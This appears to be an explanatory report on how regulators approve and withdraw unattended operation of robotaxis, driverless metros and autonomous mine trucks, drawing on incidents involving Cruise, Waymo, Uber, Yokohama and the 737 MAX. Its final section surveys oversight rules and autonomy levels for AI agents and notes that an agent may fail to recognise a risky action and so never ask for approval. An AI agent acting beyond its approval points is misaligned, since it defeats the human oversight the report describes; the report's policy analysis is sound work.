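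Insurers use a related method, called credibility, when they have little data about a new customer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies it to robotaxis whose operational design domain changes. In its basic form, the insurer gives the new data a weight of *m* / (*m* + *K*), where *m* is the distance driven and *K* is the number of miles the older data count as. Suppose a fleet averages 0.67 injury crashes per million miles elsewhere and has four in its first 2 million miles in a new city. If *K* is 10 million, the new data get a weight of one-sixth, and the estimate for the city is about 0.9 per million. A regulator who thought the new city was very different, for example because it has snow, would choose a smaller *K* to give the local crashes more weight.

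### The record of unattended metros

Driverless metros have a much longer record than robotaxis. Kobe in Japan opened an unattended line in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983. The worst accidents on driverless metros have mostly involved trains that failed to stop or ran the wrong way. In 1993 a train in Osaka overran its terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. In 2019 a train in Yokohama ran backwards and injured passengers. In 2021 a collision between two trains on a driverless line in Kuala Lumpur injured more than 200 people, but a driver was operating one of the trains manually.

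Even this record is too short to demonstrate the strictest railway target. If each of the 80 automated lines that UITP counted in 2020 ran 20 trains for 18 hours a day, they would accumulate about 10 million train-hours a year. After ten years without a particular dangerous failure, the upper bound on its rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 30 times the target of 10⁻⁹. The calculation also treats many different designs as one.

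The metro record is strong evidence that unattended trains work on closed tracks with tested signalling, and that an operator can manage passengers without staff on board. It provides little evidence about cars, which share the road with people and other vehicles. The builder of a new metro can use it as evidence by comparing the new design with a similar one that has a good service record.

### Who requires the record

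Aviation regulators require service experience before they allow expanded operations, as the FAA does when it lets airlines land in thicker fog by stages. California requires more test miles before a robotaxi company enters a new area. The DMV can also consider operating data in its decision, but the state does not set a crash rate that the existing fleet must meet.

NHTSA collects crash reports but generally does not decide whether a company may expand. It has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021, and in June 2025 it raised the damage threshold for reporting, which excluded many trivial scrapes. It uses the reports to look for defects and can order a recall. The UN rules also require reports after approval, but they do not set a crash rate that a company must meet before entering a new city.

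The federal reports also omit mileage, so outsiders can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish it. Tesla redacts the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes, so readers cannot tell who caused them. Baidu's Apollo Go service had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver by February 2026, according to Understanding AI, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every company to report mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. Regulators could then calculate a crash rate for each fleet and city without relying on a company's decision to publish a good record.

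## Mining haulage: evidence kept by the mine operator

Mine operators keep most of the evidence about their driverless trucks, whereas American robotaxi companies must file crash reports with NHTSA. In Western Australia, an operator can start using driverless trucks after notifying the regulator, without submitting a truck for testing or waiting for approval.

A loaded haul truck can weigh 400 tonnes or more. In a driverless fleet, software drives each truck along roads marked on a digital map, and staff in a control room assign its loads and routes. One person may oversee many trucks, so nobody expects that person to stop a truck that is about to hit something.

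### Notice without approval

Until 31 March 2022, an operator needed an approved project management plan before it could begin construction or mining. The State Mining Engineer aimed to assess the plan within 30 working days, according to DEMIRS, the state's former mines department. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from an earlier version of the department, describes introducing autonomous machines at an existing mine as a substantial change, for which the operator should submit an addendum to its plan. Officials therefore reviewed plans for the trucks in advance but did not test the trucks.

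The state then replaced its mine safety law with rules based on a national model for all workplaces. The mining regulations that accompany the Western Australian Government's *Work Health and Safety Act 2020* require the operator of a new mine to notify the regulator at least 45 days before mining begins. An existing mine must give 30 days' notice of an additional operation that brings new or increased risks and is either significantly different from the current work or a significant expansion of it. Replacing drivers with software would probably qualify. A notice form from the Western Australian Government (2026) has the same deadlines.

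The regulator must acknowledge the notice but does not approve it. It can ask for more information, which the operator may supply after starting work if supplying it earlier is impracticable. For activities the state classes as high-risk, the operator must also wait for a set period, but it still needs only an acknowledgement.

An iron-ore company does not need the state's permission to run driverless trucks in its mine, although the state does require approval for some other activities. Operators need authorisation to close a mine, and certain mines that handle radioactive material cannot start until the regulator approves their radiation plans.

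### What the operator must write down

Each operator must have a safety management system, which replaces the old plan and must cover all the risks at the mine. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin called the plan and the system "only vaguely comparable" in *New Western Australia Work Health and Safety (WHS) laws commence*. Mining must stop whenever a relevant part of the system is missing.

The operator must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that autonomous machines do not endanger anyone at the mine. If another company runs the trucks from a control room elsewhere, such as Perth, that company has a similar duty. The operator must also write a plan for each hazard that has a reasonable potential to kill several people at once. These hazards can include roads used by mobile machinery. The plan must contain a risk assessment and the reasons for adopting or rejecting each safeguard considered.

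| Document | When it is due | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a new mine | 45 days before mining begins | Regulator |
| Notice of an additional operation | 30 days before it begins | Regulator |
| Safety management system, including hazard plans | Before mining begins, with a review at least every three years | Inspectors and workers, on request |
| Report of a serious incident | As soon as possible | Regulator |
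| Quarterly safety report | Within 15 days of the end of the quarter | Regulator |
| Mine record of inspections, official notices and incidents | Continuously, with each entry kept for at least seven years | Inspectors, safety committee members and workers' safety representatives, on request |

The 2015 code gives more detail about the evidence for autonomous machines. WorkSafe WA, the current regulator, still publishes it, although it refers to the old law and its approval process. Mine operators, equipment manufacturers and officials wrote the code together. According to PACE Today's *WA launches world first autonomous safety codes*, they began work on it because existing mining law did not specifically cover autonomous systems.

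The code's basic criterion is that an autonomous operation should be at least as safe as one with drivers, even if it loses communication with its control system. An operator can use other methods if they are as good or better, but a court may treat the code as evidence of what was reasonably practicable.

The code divides responsibility for the evidence between the system's builder and the mine operator. The builder should supply performance specifications, test results and a description of remaining risks. The operator should assess its own site and check any equipment it provides, such as radios and servers. Before the trucks start work, staff should test them in a separate area and record every pass, failure and defect, along with the software version tested. They should also log later changes to the control system. An inspector could use these records to check whether anyone had tested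 the current version, which California's mileage requirements for robotaxis do not make possible.

When the department published the code, an international standard was still in preparation. The International Organization for Standardization published that standard as ISO 17757 in 2017 and revised it in 2019. It sets safety criteria for autonomous earth-moving machines and the systems around them, including positioning, digital maps, communications and access control. Operators and suppliers can use it as a common technical reference, but meeting it does not constitute government approval.

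### Keeping people and trucks apart

The main safeguard is a zone that only the trucks and authorised people may enter. Operators mark its edges with fences, banks of earth and signs, and control who passes through the gates. The code suggests that mine designers consider separate roads for light vehicles. An inspector can check much of this on foot, and gaps in a fence are far easier to find than weaknesses in perception software.

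Some people still have to work inside the zone. They drive the water carts that keep down dust, repair the roads and operate the excavators that load the trucks. Crewed vehicles usually carry beacons that report their positions to the control system so the trucks can keep clear of them.

The beacon's reliability depends on the radio network. If a pickup travelling at 60 km/h approaches an oncoming truck travelling at 40 km/h, and their positions reach the control system three seconds late, the vehicles are about 83 metres closer together than the screen shows. The trucks also have sensors to detect obstacles, but network delays and gaps in coverage are still part of the safety evidence. The code lists both among the things designers should consider.

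In New South Wales, a semi-autonomous bulldozer hit an excavator. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* found that the excavator's operator could not see all the bulldozers over a bank of excavated material, that radio communication had not established where they all were, and that workers had received inconsistent training in the latest procedures. According to Safety Solutions' *A semi-autonomous bulldozer hit an excavator*, the mine then fitted all its machines with a system that detects nearby machines and stops the autonomous ones. It also gave portable units to staff on foot, installed an aerial camera and increased the distance between machines.

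### An intersection missing from the ground

The digital map needs the same protection as the fence, because a change on a computer can send a truck across somebody's path. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a 2014 collision that such a change contributed to. During a night shift, a control-room operator directed an autonomous truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or marked it on the ground.

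The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know the truck's route, and when the truck turned, it was going too fast to avoid the cart. The driver had minor injuries, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *SAFETY*, which names the mine as BHP's Jimblebar.

The software had followed its map, so a test of the truck alone might have found nothing wrong. The mine needed a procedure to stop anyone activating a new intersection before someone had marked it and told the drivers. The code, published the following year, lists this mismatch between the map and the road among the risks to assess. It also recommends restricting who can change settings and keeping a record of each change. An inspector could check the procedure by choosing a recent change to the map and visiting that location.

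### When a stopped truck moves again

Autonomous trucks stop when they lose contact with the control system, and staff can stop them remotely in an emergency. Stopping removes the immediate danger of a collision, but someone may then have to approach the truck.

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss that began when a trailer providing wireless coverage failed and two trucks stopped as designed. The mine sent two operators to recover the trucks manually. As they tried to climb aboard, both trucks unexpectedly drove forward.

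In May 2021, WorkSafe WA recommended that mines define when a truck is safe to approach and make that state recognisable to people beside it. It also called for robust networks and a risk assessment wherever mines allow staff to override safety controls. It suggested that mines consider moving a stranded truck by remote control, or having it follow another vehicle, so that nobody has to board it.

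At a mine, the minimal risk condition also has to protect the people who come to recover the truck. The operator's evidence should include recovery drills, because a test that ends when the truck stops would leave out the most dangerous part of this incident.

### Collisions between driverless trucks

In March 2019, heavy rain made the roads slippery at Jimblebar, and one autonomous truck slid into another. The loaded truck was travelling at 27 km/h and the empty one at 14 km/h, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*. Nobody was hurt, because no workers were nearby.

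BHP had procedures for reducing speed but had not applied them to the autonomous fleet, and said the rain had come suddenly. *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, an article in the Australian mine safety journal AMSJ, reports that the regulator ordered the company to put adequate controls in place while it investigated. The code's only advice on weather was a general example of stopping work in adverse conditions.

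The speed limit mattered because trucks need more distance to stop when rain reduces their grip. A truck travelling at 27 km/h and braking at 3 m/s² stops in about 9 metres. If rain reduces the braking to 1 m/s², it needs about 28 metres, and on a downhill slope of one in ten it will hardly slow down. On level ground, cutting the speed to 15 km/h brings the distance back to about 9 metres. An operator therefore needs evidence that it can measure or predict loss of grip and slow the whole fleet in time.

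The month before, two autonomous trucks had collided at low speed at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine. The regulator was still discussing the outcome of the Fortescue investigation with the company when AMSJ reported on the Jimblebar collision.

### What New South Wales requires

New South Wales left even more to the operator. In September 2022 its chief inspector of mines, Burns (2022), explained in *NSW Mine Safety Legislation* that a mine did not have to tell the regulator it was introducing autonomous equipment. The mine also did not need the regulator's approval for the equipment or for its plan to manage traffic hazards. The regulator could still prohibit the equipment if it thought workers might be at serious risk, and order changes to a plan that broke the rules.

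The state had much less autonomous mining to regulate. One open-cut mine had a modest fleet of autonomous haul trucks, and two underground mines had autonomous loaders. Other companies were voluntarily discussing their plans with the regulator, which Burns considered very important at the feasibility stage. Western Australia's 30-day notice ensures that its regulator hears about a major change, but the notice comes after the company has bought the trucks and built the network, when a fundamental design change would be expensive.

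### Whether operators should hold the evidence

The case for this approach is strongest where the operator controls nearly everything the trucks will meet. It builds the roads, sets the speed limits and decides who may enter. It can also train every worker, which a robotaxi company cannot do with pedestrians. Mines also change constantly as excavators move and new roads open, so a permit for one fixed layout would soon be out of date.

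Taking drivers out of the trucks also removes people from danger. Two trucks with drivers might also have collided in the rain at Jimblebar, with a person in each cab. In the water-cart collision, the recovery near miss and the bulldozer accident, the people at risk were working alongside the machines, so an inspector with limited time should look first at how the mine manages interactions between people and machines.

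The Western Australian incidents all happened while the state still required approved plans, so prior approval would not necessarily have prevented them. They involved an unmarked intersection, a sudden storm and a recovery that went wrong, all problems of daily operation that are hard to see in a plan. Approval may still have prevented other accidents by forcing companies to correct weak plans, but incident reports don't record accidents that were prevented.

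The weakness is that nobody outside the company has to judge the evidence before work starts. Critics of safety cases warn that a company may overlook hazards in a system it has already paid for. An inspector may arrive only after an accident. The fines for breaking the specific rules are also small for a large mining company, at up to A$35,000 for failing to control the risks of autonomous machines and A$21,000 for starting without notice. Serious breaches of the general safety duties carry much heavier penalties, and companies can no longer pay their directors' fines, as Gilbert + Tobin note.

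Workers provide some independent scrutiny. They can read the safety management system, and their representatives can see the mine record. Workers know whether people follow the procedures, but few could assess the truck's software or the reliability of its brakes.

The public sees much less. The quarterly reports cover injuries, incidents and hours worked by people, but the items the regulations specify do not include the hours or distance driverless trucks run. Without those figures, nobody can calculate an accident rate for these trucks from the reports.

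A single mine would struggle to show that it meets the code's criterion of being at least as safe as a mine with drivers. Suppose trucks with drivers have one serious collision per million hours. A mine with 50 driverless trucks, each running 6,000 hours a year, would accumulate 300,000 hours in a year. If it had no serious collisions in that time, the rule of three would still put the upper limit on its rate at one per 100,000 hours, ten times the rate with drivers. Ten such mines would together accumulate three million hours, and if none had a serious collision, the limit would fall to one per million hours. That calculation requires figures from all ten mines, and the regulator is the obvious body to collect them.

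## Why regulators have withdrawn or narrowed permission

A regulator can withdraw permission for unattended operation only if it learns that something has gone wrong. It learns much of this from the company itself, so the reporting rules largely determine which problems it hears about.

### What companies must report after approval

NHTSA requires the companies it names to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives a company five days to report a crash if anyone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or a vehicle needed towing. The company must report a less serious crash by the middle of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated car hit something, or no other vehicle was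 involved. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

A car can be "in a crash" under this order without touching anyone, for example if it brakes suddenly and causes two other cars to collide, but there has to be an impact. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses because companies would have more to report. NHTSA also learns of defects from complaints and news reports. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to write it into permanent regulations.

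A driverless car that passes between traffic cones and drives past road workers without hitting anything produces no federal crash report. California also has report forms for system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking, none of which need involve a collision. The California DMV also requires companies to send it a copy of any federal defect report on the day they file it. Even these reports might not cover the car among the cones if it never brakes hard, gets stuck or detects a fault.

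Under the UN rules of June 2026, the manufacturer reports significant events from its in-service monitoring to the approval authority. Only the country that granted a type approval can withdraw it. Under the 1958 agreement, another country that finds vehicles breaking the rules must notify the approval authority, and may ban unsafe vehicles in its own territory until the manufacturer corrects them.

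### California's powers to restrict and suspend

A Californian deployment permit has no expiry date. It lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, so there is no renewal at which the company has to prove its case again. The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before it acts against a permit, but the California DMV's rules also list grounds for acting immediately. The main ones for a robotaxi company are:

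- The company has misrepresented information about the safety of its driving system.
- It has deployed automated functions that it did not disclose in its application.
- Its driving system is under an open federal recall, in which case the DMV can suspend only the recalled vehicles.
- The DMV determines that the service poses an "imminent hazard".

The company can ask for a hearing, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

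The rules adopted in 2026 also let the DMV take milder measures. It can limit the number of cars or restrict them to certain areas, types of road, weather or hours. It can also require a test driver or support employee in each car, which would end unattended operation without ending the service. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose any of these restrictions immediately. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

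The DMV had used a milder measure before these rules existed. In August 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the DMV investigated, and Cruise agreed.

### Cruise and the missing footage

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, moving about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

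A Cruise car dragged an injured person along the road while pulling over after a collision. Regulators normally want a car to pull over after a collision, and the manoeuvre was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Cruise later explained, in a recall of 950 cars, that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision from the side.

Cruise met the California DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full recording and received it on 13 October. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

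Cruise said it had shown the whole video. It later hired a law firm, which found that employees had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had expected officials to notice the dragging without being told. The DMV argued that the omission hindered its ability to judge the cars' safety in time, whether or not Cruise had intended to deceive it.

A separate order suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing. Although the accident had happened under the deployment permit, the California DMV (2023) reasoned that the test cars might respond to an injured pedestrian in the same way. Cruise kept its permit for testing with safety drivers. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no length for the suspensions. To have them lifted, Cruise had to show that it had taken appropriate action to correct the deficiencies, but the orders did not specify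 a test it had to pass.

Once the DMV believed that Cruise had left out the dragging, the worst part of the accident, it had reason to doubt the company's other evidence too. That made it hard to limit its response to how the software behaves after a collision. Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. NHTSA also fined Cruise $1.5 million for crash reports that omitted the dragging.

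### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo gave the spring and summer dates below in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers gives the later counts in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricts freeway driving. |
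| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, passing between the cones. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software on 3,871 cars as part of a recall. Freeway driving resumes from 25 June. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents. |
| 9 November | Three more. |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. |
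| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, covering 4,488 cars, with no final fix. |

Two events in early November led to the ban. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front to slow it down.

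Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, but the DMV found an imminent hazard because the cars kept entering areas where people and equipment were working. The DMV stressed that this had happened after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" following the May incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

The summer update appears not to have solved the problem. Waymo listed 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and there were 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The comparison is rough, because nobody has published how many closures the cars passed in each period, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the first period. The rate per closure could have fallen if the service had grown between the two periods.

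Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes did not resolve the DMV's concern, because the figure is an average that excludes freeways and counts only crashes. The incidents also came in groups. Seven cars running the same software past the same cones are likely to make the same mistake, whereas seven human drivers would probably not all make it. A road crew could therefore face several cars making that mistake in one night, even if the fleet's average were excellent.

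The California DMV barred Waymo from operating on freeways without a trained person behind the wheel, but the company's cars still operate on city streets. Waymo also halted freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not given a timetable or a numerical standard for reliability.

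The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how much testing such proof could require. If cars with safety drivers pass 300 different closures without trying to enter one, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. At 20 closures a night, that would take 15 nights. But with a 1% error rate, a driverless fleet that met 50 closures a night could still enter one about every other night. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 closures without an error, or about five months of testing. Sending 100 cars past the same three closures would not count as 300 trials, because the cars make the same mistakes.

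### Uber's test car in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a safety driver, so this was attended operation, although Arizona also allowed cars to drive with nobody on board.

The NTSB found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, which left the safety driver as the main protection.

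After the crash, Uber immediately stopped testing in every city. Eight days after the crash, Governor Doug Ducey suspended its tests throughout Arizona without saying what evidence Uber would need to resume them. The NTSB criticised the state's oversight. Arizona had asked for little evidence before the tests began, so it had no safety case to reopen and no agreed claim to check against the crash.

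Uber closed its Arizona operation in May 2018. When it returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, it had in effect gone back to an earlier stage of testing, with two employees in each car, speeds below 25 mph and no driving in darkness or bad weather.

### The train that ran backwards in Yokohama

On 1 June 2019, a train on Yokohama's Seaside Line left its terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffer stop about 25 metres away, injuring more than a dozen people. The line had by then run without staff on board for about 25 years.

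A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, so they stayed set to the previous direction. The rest of the control system operated as though the direction had changed and ordered the train to depart. The approved design was based on the assumption that losing this command could not send a train the wrong way.

The operator stopped the line immediately and reopened it three days later with drivers. Unattended running resumed at the end of August, after engineers changed the circuits so that a train without a valid direction signal could not start. The transport ministry told other operators of driverless trains to check their equipment for similar faults.

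The line could reopen quickly because its trains still had manual controls and the company had qualified drivers. A person cannot drive a robotaxi built without a steering wheel, so a regulator who loses confidence in the vehicle has fewer ways to keep the service running.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX on the basis of a mistaken assumption about how quickly its two pilots would respond to an automatic function. After the first crash, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots clearer instructions for countering the function. Boeing began work on new software, and the 737 MAX stayed in service.

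That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. A congressional committee later revealed the estimate. The second crash was in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and EASA did so the day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March, when satellite data and evidence from the wreckage indicated that the two flights had behaved similarly.

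The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. Boeing had to make MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, compare two sensors, limit how often it could act and ensure that pilots could always overpower it. Airlines had to rewire the aircraft, retrain pilots in simulators and test-fly each aircraft before it carried passengers. EASA did its own review and cleared the aircraft two months after the FAA. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, and that pilots' manuals lacked information about it as a result.

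### What prompted each decision

A reversal trigger is an event or finding that leads a regulator to suspend, narrow or withdraw permission. Several of these cases had more than one.

| Case | Reversal trigger | Speed | Scope | Needed to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | A death | 8 days | All Uber's tests in Arizona | Not specified |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | A second crash, which exposed a false assumption | 3 days after the second crash, 135 after the first | All aircraft of the type | New software, rewiring, pilot training, test flights |
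| Yokohama, 2019 | Injuries, and a failure the design had not allowed for | Operator stopped at once | Unattended running on the line | New circuits and checks |
| Cruise, 2023 | Further harm to an injured person, and misleading the regulator | 22 days, or 11 after the DMV received the full video | All driverless operation in California | "Appropriate action", not defined |
| Waymo, 2026 | Repetition after a claimed fix | 5 days after the police incident | Freeways in California | Proof of reliable behaviour, with no figure |

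Serious harm made officials act quickly, but they could learn little from it alone about how far the problem extended. Arizona suspended all of Uber's tests partly because it did not know which conditions were safe. The DMV could limit Waymo's restriction to freeways because it knew where the cars had gone wrong.

A false assumption affects every machine built on it, so regulators around the world grounded the whole 737 MAX fleet after two crashes, and Japan's ministry looked beyond Yokohama. The remedy is also easier to specify than in the other cases, because engineers know which part of the argument failed. This is probably why the 737 MAX and the Yokohama trains returned to service with specific design changes, while Cruise had to satisfy a general condition.

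Repetition is informative because it is evidence against the company's explanation as well as its machine. Suppose a regulator is 90% confident that a fix works. If it does, there is a 2% chance of another incident within six months, and if it does not, the chance is 80%. After one more incident, the regulator's confidence should fall to

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 18%

A single harmless incident after a claimed fix can justify a stronger response than the first incident did, because the company has already had a chance to diagnose the problem.

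Misleading the regulator has the widest effect where approval depends on the company's own account. A Californian safety case consists largely of descriptions that officials cannot fully check, so one serious omission weakens every part of it. Aviation authorities can more easily repeat the analysis and flight tests themselves, as EASA did for the 737 MAX.

### Events that cost nobody their permission

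In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had already received an update, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the update was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

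This is the same pattern as on the freeways, and children getting off a bus are at least as vulnerable as road workers. NHTSA responded with an investigation, partly because it deals with defects and does not grant operating permits. In Austin, Texas, where many of the violations occurred, the school district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo declined, and the district had no power to make it stop.

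Rio Tinto also kept its accreditation after its driverless ore train collision in May 2024. The collision was serious in engineering terms, but it hurt nobody and happened on a private railway in a remote area. Because ONRSR accredits the company and not its trains, one accident need not end the accreditation if the company can find and correct the cause. The weakness of this approach is that outsiders cannot easily tell whether the regulator was satisfied by the evidence or simply reluctant to stop a large export business.

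### Whether to fix the triggers in advance

None of these regulators acted because a crash rate or incident count had crossed a preannounced limit. California's list contains one fairly mechanical trigger, an open recall, but the DMV "may" suspend in that case and does not have to. At the end of November, Waymo's whole fleet was under a recall with no final fix, and its cars were still carrying passengers on city streets.

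The case for fixed numbers is that a service is hard to stop once it is running, because passengers depend on it, the company has spent heavily, and each incident looks like an exception. Potter quotes Waymo as calling the November episodes "largely isolated incidents". With a limit agreed before launch, officials would avoid that argument and the company would know what it had to achieve. In the strongest example, the 737 MAX, the FAA had a written forecast of about 15 crashes three months before the second crash, but no rule required it to ground the aircraft at that figure.

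The main difficulty is setting the limit. Suppose a good fleet averages one closed-lane incident a month and a bad one averages four, and the incidents are independent. The table shows how often each fleet would reach each of two possible limits.

| Limit in one month | Good fleet reaches it | Bad fleet reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 8% | 76% |
| 5 incidents | 0.4% | 37% |

A limit of three incidents a month gives the good fleet a 63% chance of at least one undeserved restriction in a year. A limit of five reduces that to about 4%, but the regulator will probably miss the bad fleet in its first month. The limit also has to grow with the fleet. If the good company doubles its service and its incidents double to two a month, its chance of reaching three in a given month rises from 8% to 32%. Clustered incidents make an undeserved restriction more likely still, since one badly marked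 closure could catch three cars within an hour, enough to reach the limit.

A fixed limit on incidents also gives the company a reason to report fewer of them. California had this problem with counts of takeovers by safety drivers, even though those counts affected only reputations. If a sixth incident would bar the company from freeways, employees would have a reason to decide that a car had "approached" a closed lane rather than entered it. The regulator would need its own sources, such as road crews and police, to check the count. Automatic suspension for open recalls has a similar drawback, because a company could avoid it by delaying a recall until the new software was ready.

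Regulators also cannot set limits in advance for some of the most important events, because nobody has thought of them yet. For example, no regulator would have set a limit for a vehicle pulling over on top of a pedestrian.

Regulators can set triggers in advance without using numbers. A regulator could announce that if a problem recurs after the company has declared it solved, it will restrict the service in those conditions until the company explains the recurrence. Such a rule could have barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in October, after the first of the new closed-lane incidents. Numerical triggers could then be limited to requiring the company to explain a bad month within a few days, while officials decide whether to act.

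## What is now asked before AI agents are given more autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction. A coding agent, for example, can read a program, change it, run the tests and publish the result. The main AI laws and commitments do not require permission before such an agent works unsupervised. AI companies mostly choose their own tests and decide when a model is ready. Some must then publish or report the results. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

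### Laws and commitments

The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose AI models since August 2025. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations normally counts as posing systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model, but it does not license models before release.

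The Act is stricter about listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system, which for most of these uses it does itself, and people must be able to oversee the system and stop it. These duties depend mainly on what the system is for, so a simple program that ranks job applicants is covered, while an agent that writes software unsupervised for days may not be. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

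California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and of any part outside evaluators played. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. The state sets no minimum amount of testing for these models, although it does for robotaxis.

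Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access, require human approval at important points such as irreversible actions, test the agent, introduce it gradually and monitor it afterwards. The advice resembles the staged introduction of driverless trains, but it is voluntary, and officials do not check the results of one stage before the next begins.

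In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' December report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before those standards exist.

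### A scale of autonomy and a certificate

Regulators of trains and cars can write rules for GoA4 or SAE Level 4 because the industries agree on what those grades mean. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) points out that AI has no agreed equivalent and warns that, without one, regulators could apply the same standard to very different agents.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels based on the user's role.

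| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for particular steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Answers only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something risky |
| 5 | Observer | Can watch the agent and switch it off |

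Level 5 is unattended operation if nobody is assigned to watch continuously. Level 4 resembles SAE Level 3, because in both the person depends on the machine to ask for help. Unlike a car at motorway speed, an agent can usually wait for an answer, but it may not recognise that an action is risky and so never ask.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from ability. Designers can make a very capable agent ask permission for every step or let a poor one run without asking. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to classify and measure agents, concludes from this that benchmark scores are not enough and that tests should also measure how much user involvement an agent requests.

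They also proposed an autonomy certificate, a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A third-party body would issue it for a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. Other developers and agents could read it before dealing with the agent.

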